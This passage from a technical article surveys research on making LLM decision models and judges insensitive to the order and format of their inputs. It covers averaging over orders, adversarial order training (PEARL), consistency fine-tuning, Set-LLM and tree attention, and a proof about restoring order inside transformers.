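The full average gives "scam". Square B gives the same verdict with three orders instead of six, but square A gives "legitimate". Each square puts each option in each position once, but neither balances which option comes before which. "Scam" comes before "spam" in two of the three orders in square A and in only one in square B. If software rotates whatever order it receives, the verdict still depends on that order. To prevent this, the software has to sort the options first and always build the same square, which again fixes a choice that may be poor. A majority vote over all six orders would not help here because it ends in a three-three tie.

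Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, measured the benefit of averaging. A decision model takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Developers use such models to route documents or choose an agent's next tool. The researchers tested each question in as many orders as it had options and calculated

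accuracy drop = average accuracy − share of questions answered correctly in every tested order

With 4 options, the number of questions OpenAI's Decisions API answered correctly in every order was 97.8% of the number it answered correctly on average. With 151 options, that figure fell to 44.2%, partly because more orders were tested.

Liu and colleagues compared the remedies by applying each one to the same baseline, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had fine-tuned. Averaged over seven datasets, the baseline had an accuracy drop of 10.4 points. Averaging over 2, 4 and 8 random orders reduced the drop to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 points and raised average accuracy slightly. On questions with up to ten options, the drop was 8.7 points with a full set of rotations and 7.8 with eight random orders. The researchers suspect that rotation preserves too much of the relative order.

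They also tried a correction that needs less compute. It uses 5% of the questions to estimate how strongly the model favours each position, then divides that preference out of every answer. The drop grew to 12.5 points, mostly because the estimates were noisy on the small datasets. On the larger datasets, the drop hardly changed. The order effects evidently differed from question to question, so a single correction couldn't remove them.

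### Training on difficult orders

Training does the extra computation in advance, so the finished model needs only one call. The simplest method reshuffles the options each time the model goes through the training data. In the same comparison, two rounds of this reduced the drop only from 10.4 to 9.8 points. Four rounds reduced it to 9.5, but average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell from 59.5% to 57.1%, probably because the model overfitted the repeated questions.

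Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, trained models on difficult orders instead of random ones. They worked with prompts that contain several solved examples before a new task. A second, smaller network proposes an order of the examples that should make the language model fail, and the language model then learns from that order. The two networks take turns to improve:

min_θ max_φ [ L(θ, φ) − β × H(φ) ]

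θ stands for the language model's parameters, φ for the proposer's, and L for the language model's loss. H penalises proposals that blend several orders, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The method resembles the adversarial search for bad table orders described earlier, except that the language model also trains on each bad order. After training, the developer discards the proposer.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on four tasks it had not trained on, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference answer:

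| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst order | PEARL, average | PEARL, worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

With four worked examples, PEARL raised the score under the worst example order by 9 points, while random shuffling during training raised it by about 1. The worst-order score was still 23.5 points below the average. The experiment varied only the order of worked examples, so PEARL's benefit for the order of fields in a record is unknown.

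### Equal quality, different decisions

Comparing judges only by accuracy or ranking quality may not reveal whether such training worked. Frohmann and colleagues trained five versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to score the relevance of passages to a query, with 20 passages in each prompt. The versions differed by at most 0.010 on nDCG@10, a standard measure from 0 to 1 of how well the top ten results are ranked.

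The researchers then kept every passage above a fixed score and repeated this with the passages in other orders. They measured how well the retained sets matched:

overlap = passages retained both times / passages retained at least once

The average overlap ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across the five versions. If each run keeps ten passages, an overlap of 0.67 means that two runs share eight, and 0.82 means they share nine. A ranking measure captures little of this difference because passages near the cutoff can move in or out while the top ten stay much the same. A messaging service that scores reports in batches would have the same problem, since the order within a batch could determine which reports reach a moderator.

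The steadiest version came from a method called order-consistency fine-tuning, which scores the same passages in N different orders and minimises

loss = mean (s₁ − y)² + λ × (1/N) × Σᵢ mean (sᵢ − s̄)²

The score in order i is sᵢ, the average over the N orders is s̄, and y is the target score from a teacher model. The means are over passages. The first term keeps the scores accurate, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises disagreement between orders. Without the first term, the model could minimise the second with scores unrelated to relevance. Frohmann and colleagues used two orders, which roughly doubled the computation in each training step.

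One call to the consistency-trained model produced steadier sets than averaging ten calls to the untrained model, with an overlap of 0.84 against 0.71. The training left much more instability in a task closer to judging, in which models chose the best and worst of several chatbot responses. The chosen pair changed between two orders 87% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 66% after consistency training. Averaging ten calls to the untrained model did slightly better, at 64%.

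When each prompt contains only one passage, there is no passage order to affect the score. A model trained to score passages this way matched the ranking quality of the batch scorer (0.466 against 0.459), which can score several passages in one prompt. But on questions that required combining several documents, the batch scorer's ranking quality was 0.043 higher when it scored the documents together rather than separately.

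### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer modify an ordinary language model so that the order of items in a set doesn't affect its output. The prompt for their variant, Set-LLM, marks which parts form a set, such as the answer options of a question.

The first change is to start every field in a set at the same position. If the instructions to a judge take up positions 0 to 9 and the four fields of the reported message form a set, each field starts at position 10, so its position doesn't depend on whether it came first or last. The words within a field keep their order.

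The other change is to the attention mask. Set-LLM drops the causal mask for the prompt, because that mask alone would let a model reconstruct the order. In its place it uses

Mᵢⱼ = 0 if tokens i and j are in different members of the same set, and 1 otherwise

where 1 means that token i can attend to token j. Tokens in the answer can still attend only to the prompt and to earlier parts of the answer.

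Shared positions would not be enough without this mask. For example, one record might have `earlier_reports: 3` and `account_age_days: 12`, and another might have the two numbers swapped. If both keys have the same number of tokens, the two records contain the same tokens at the same positions, so the model can't tell them apart without the mask. The mask lets each number attend to its own key but not the other. Information can still pass between fields indirectly, through the instruction tokens.

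Egressy and Stühmer prove that Set-LLM's output is the same for every order of the set. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the science test ARC-Challenge. The ordinary version averaged 55.2% across all orders of the options but was right in every order on 23.7% of questions. Set-LLM scored 57.8% by both measures, and 51.3% with the shared positions but without the set mask. The comparison was also run on five models and four tests. After both versions received some extra training, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. In 16 of the 20, a single Set-LLM call also beat a majority vote over up to 24 orders.

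The method requires further training and access to the model's internals, so customers of a commercial service can't use it. The options also have to be listed without numbers or letters, because a label such as "A" would show the model their order. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions, not records.

### Order-invariant decision models

Liu and colleagues compared three remedies that make a decision model's answer independent of the order of its options:

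- **Tree attention** gives every option the same starting position. An option's tokens can attend to the question and to earlier tokens in the same option, but not to other options. A final token attends to everything and determines the answer.
- **Separate encoding** processes the question and each option on its own, then compares the resulting representations.
- **The filtered ensemble** first asks about each option alone, with a yes-or-no question. It keeps the most probable options until they account for 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three, and averages over rotations of that shortlist.

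The table shows the averages over the seven datasets and the median time for one question with 151 options:

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 41 ms |
| Average of 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 268 ms |
| Filtered ensemble | 68.5% | 0 | 2,768 ms |
| Separate encoding | 60.5% | 0 | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 44 ms |
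| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 44 ms |

Separate encoding is inaccurate because the model processes each option without access to the question. Accuracy was especially low on questions with a negation, at 44.4% compared with 68.0% for the baseline. When asked which item does not belong to the family of electromagnetic waves, the model chose X-rays instead of sound. X-rays match the topic, and the model could not take the word "not" into account when it processed that option.

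With tree attention, the model uses the question when it processes each option, and it loses no accuracy on average if it is also trained this way. Reordering the options can change its answer only through rounding error, because the hardware then adds the same numbers in a different sequence. With the usual 16-bit precision, this changed the answer for at most 0.06% of pairs of orders on any dataset, and with 32-bit precision it never did.

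An order-sensitive model can be more accurate than an invariant one. A 4-billion-parameter model with tree attention scored 74.3% in every order. Mammoth, an order-sensitive model with 27 billion parameters, answered 82.2% of questions correctly in every tested order. An operator who cares about correct verdicts might reasonably prefer Mammoth.

### Restoring the order inside a model

Since a conventional program can sort a record so easily, one might expect a language model to learn to do the same internally. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, prove that a simplified model can't, under these assumptions:

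- The model has any number of attention layers with a causal mask, but none of the other processing layers found in real language models.
- Its input consists of a shuffled sequence and an explicit description of the shuffle.
- It has to reproduce the original sequence in its internal states, in consecutive positions, without adding any tokens.

For any choice of weights and any shuffle that moves something, there is a sequence that the model fails to restore.

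The proof follows from the causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. Suppose the original order is A, B, C. The description of the shuffle takes up positions 1 to 3, and the shuffled items B, A, C take up positions 4 to 6. The restored sequence can start no later than position 4, so A has to be restored at position 4 or earlier. But A is at position 5, and the mask keeps earlier positions from drawing on it. Every shuffle moves at least one item to a later position, so restoring the order always requires moving information to an earlier position, which adding layers can't do.

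Alur and colleagues also show two ways around the result. Without the causal mask, two layers are enough. In a small experiment with sequences of ten items, removing the mask reduced the error from the level of random guessing to almost zero. Two layers are also enough with the mask if the input ends with as many blank tokens as there are items, because the model can assemble the restored sequence there. The researchers conjecture that reasoning tokens may help partly by providing such space, regardless of their content. Sending a prompt twice also gives the model later positions to work in, which may partly explain why repetition helps.

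The theorem leaves open whether an ordinary language model can give verdicts that don't depend on order. Restoring the order is one way to do this, but a judge may not need it. For example, to check whether any of ten accounts has earlier reports, the final token can attend to all ten and ignore their positions. The proof also covers only exact restoration for every possible sequence, so a model could still be nearly always consistent on real records.

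### Remedies for format

Most of these remedies apply only to order. Averaging over orders, PEARL and consistency training, as tested, rearrange the same pieces of text, while Set-LLM and tree attention stop the model from using the order of those pieces. Changing from JSON to prose changes the pieces. Set-LLM would give the same result whether `sender_verified: false` came before or after `earlier_reports: 3`, but its guarantee doesn't cover rewriting the two fields as "an unverified account with three earlier reports", or writing a table column by column instead of row by row. Frohmann and colleagues found that scores varied with the wording of the prompt even when the order stayed the same.

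An operator can fix the format as well as the field order, for example by writing every record in JSON with alphabetical keys. The judge will still make any errors that the chosen format or order causes. If the answer must also follow a set format, letting the model reason before it fills in the required fields recovers much of the accuracy lost to that format, but the verdict can still depend on how the record was written.

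An operator could also run the reported message as JSON, YAML and prose and average the three results. Averaging over all orders makes the result exactly invariant to order, but there is no complete list of ways to write a record, so a fourth format could still produce a different verdict. Consistency training could likewise penalise disagreement between JSON and prose versions of the same record, but Frohmann and colleagues applied the penalty only to disagreement between orders.
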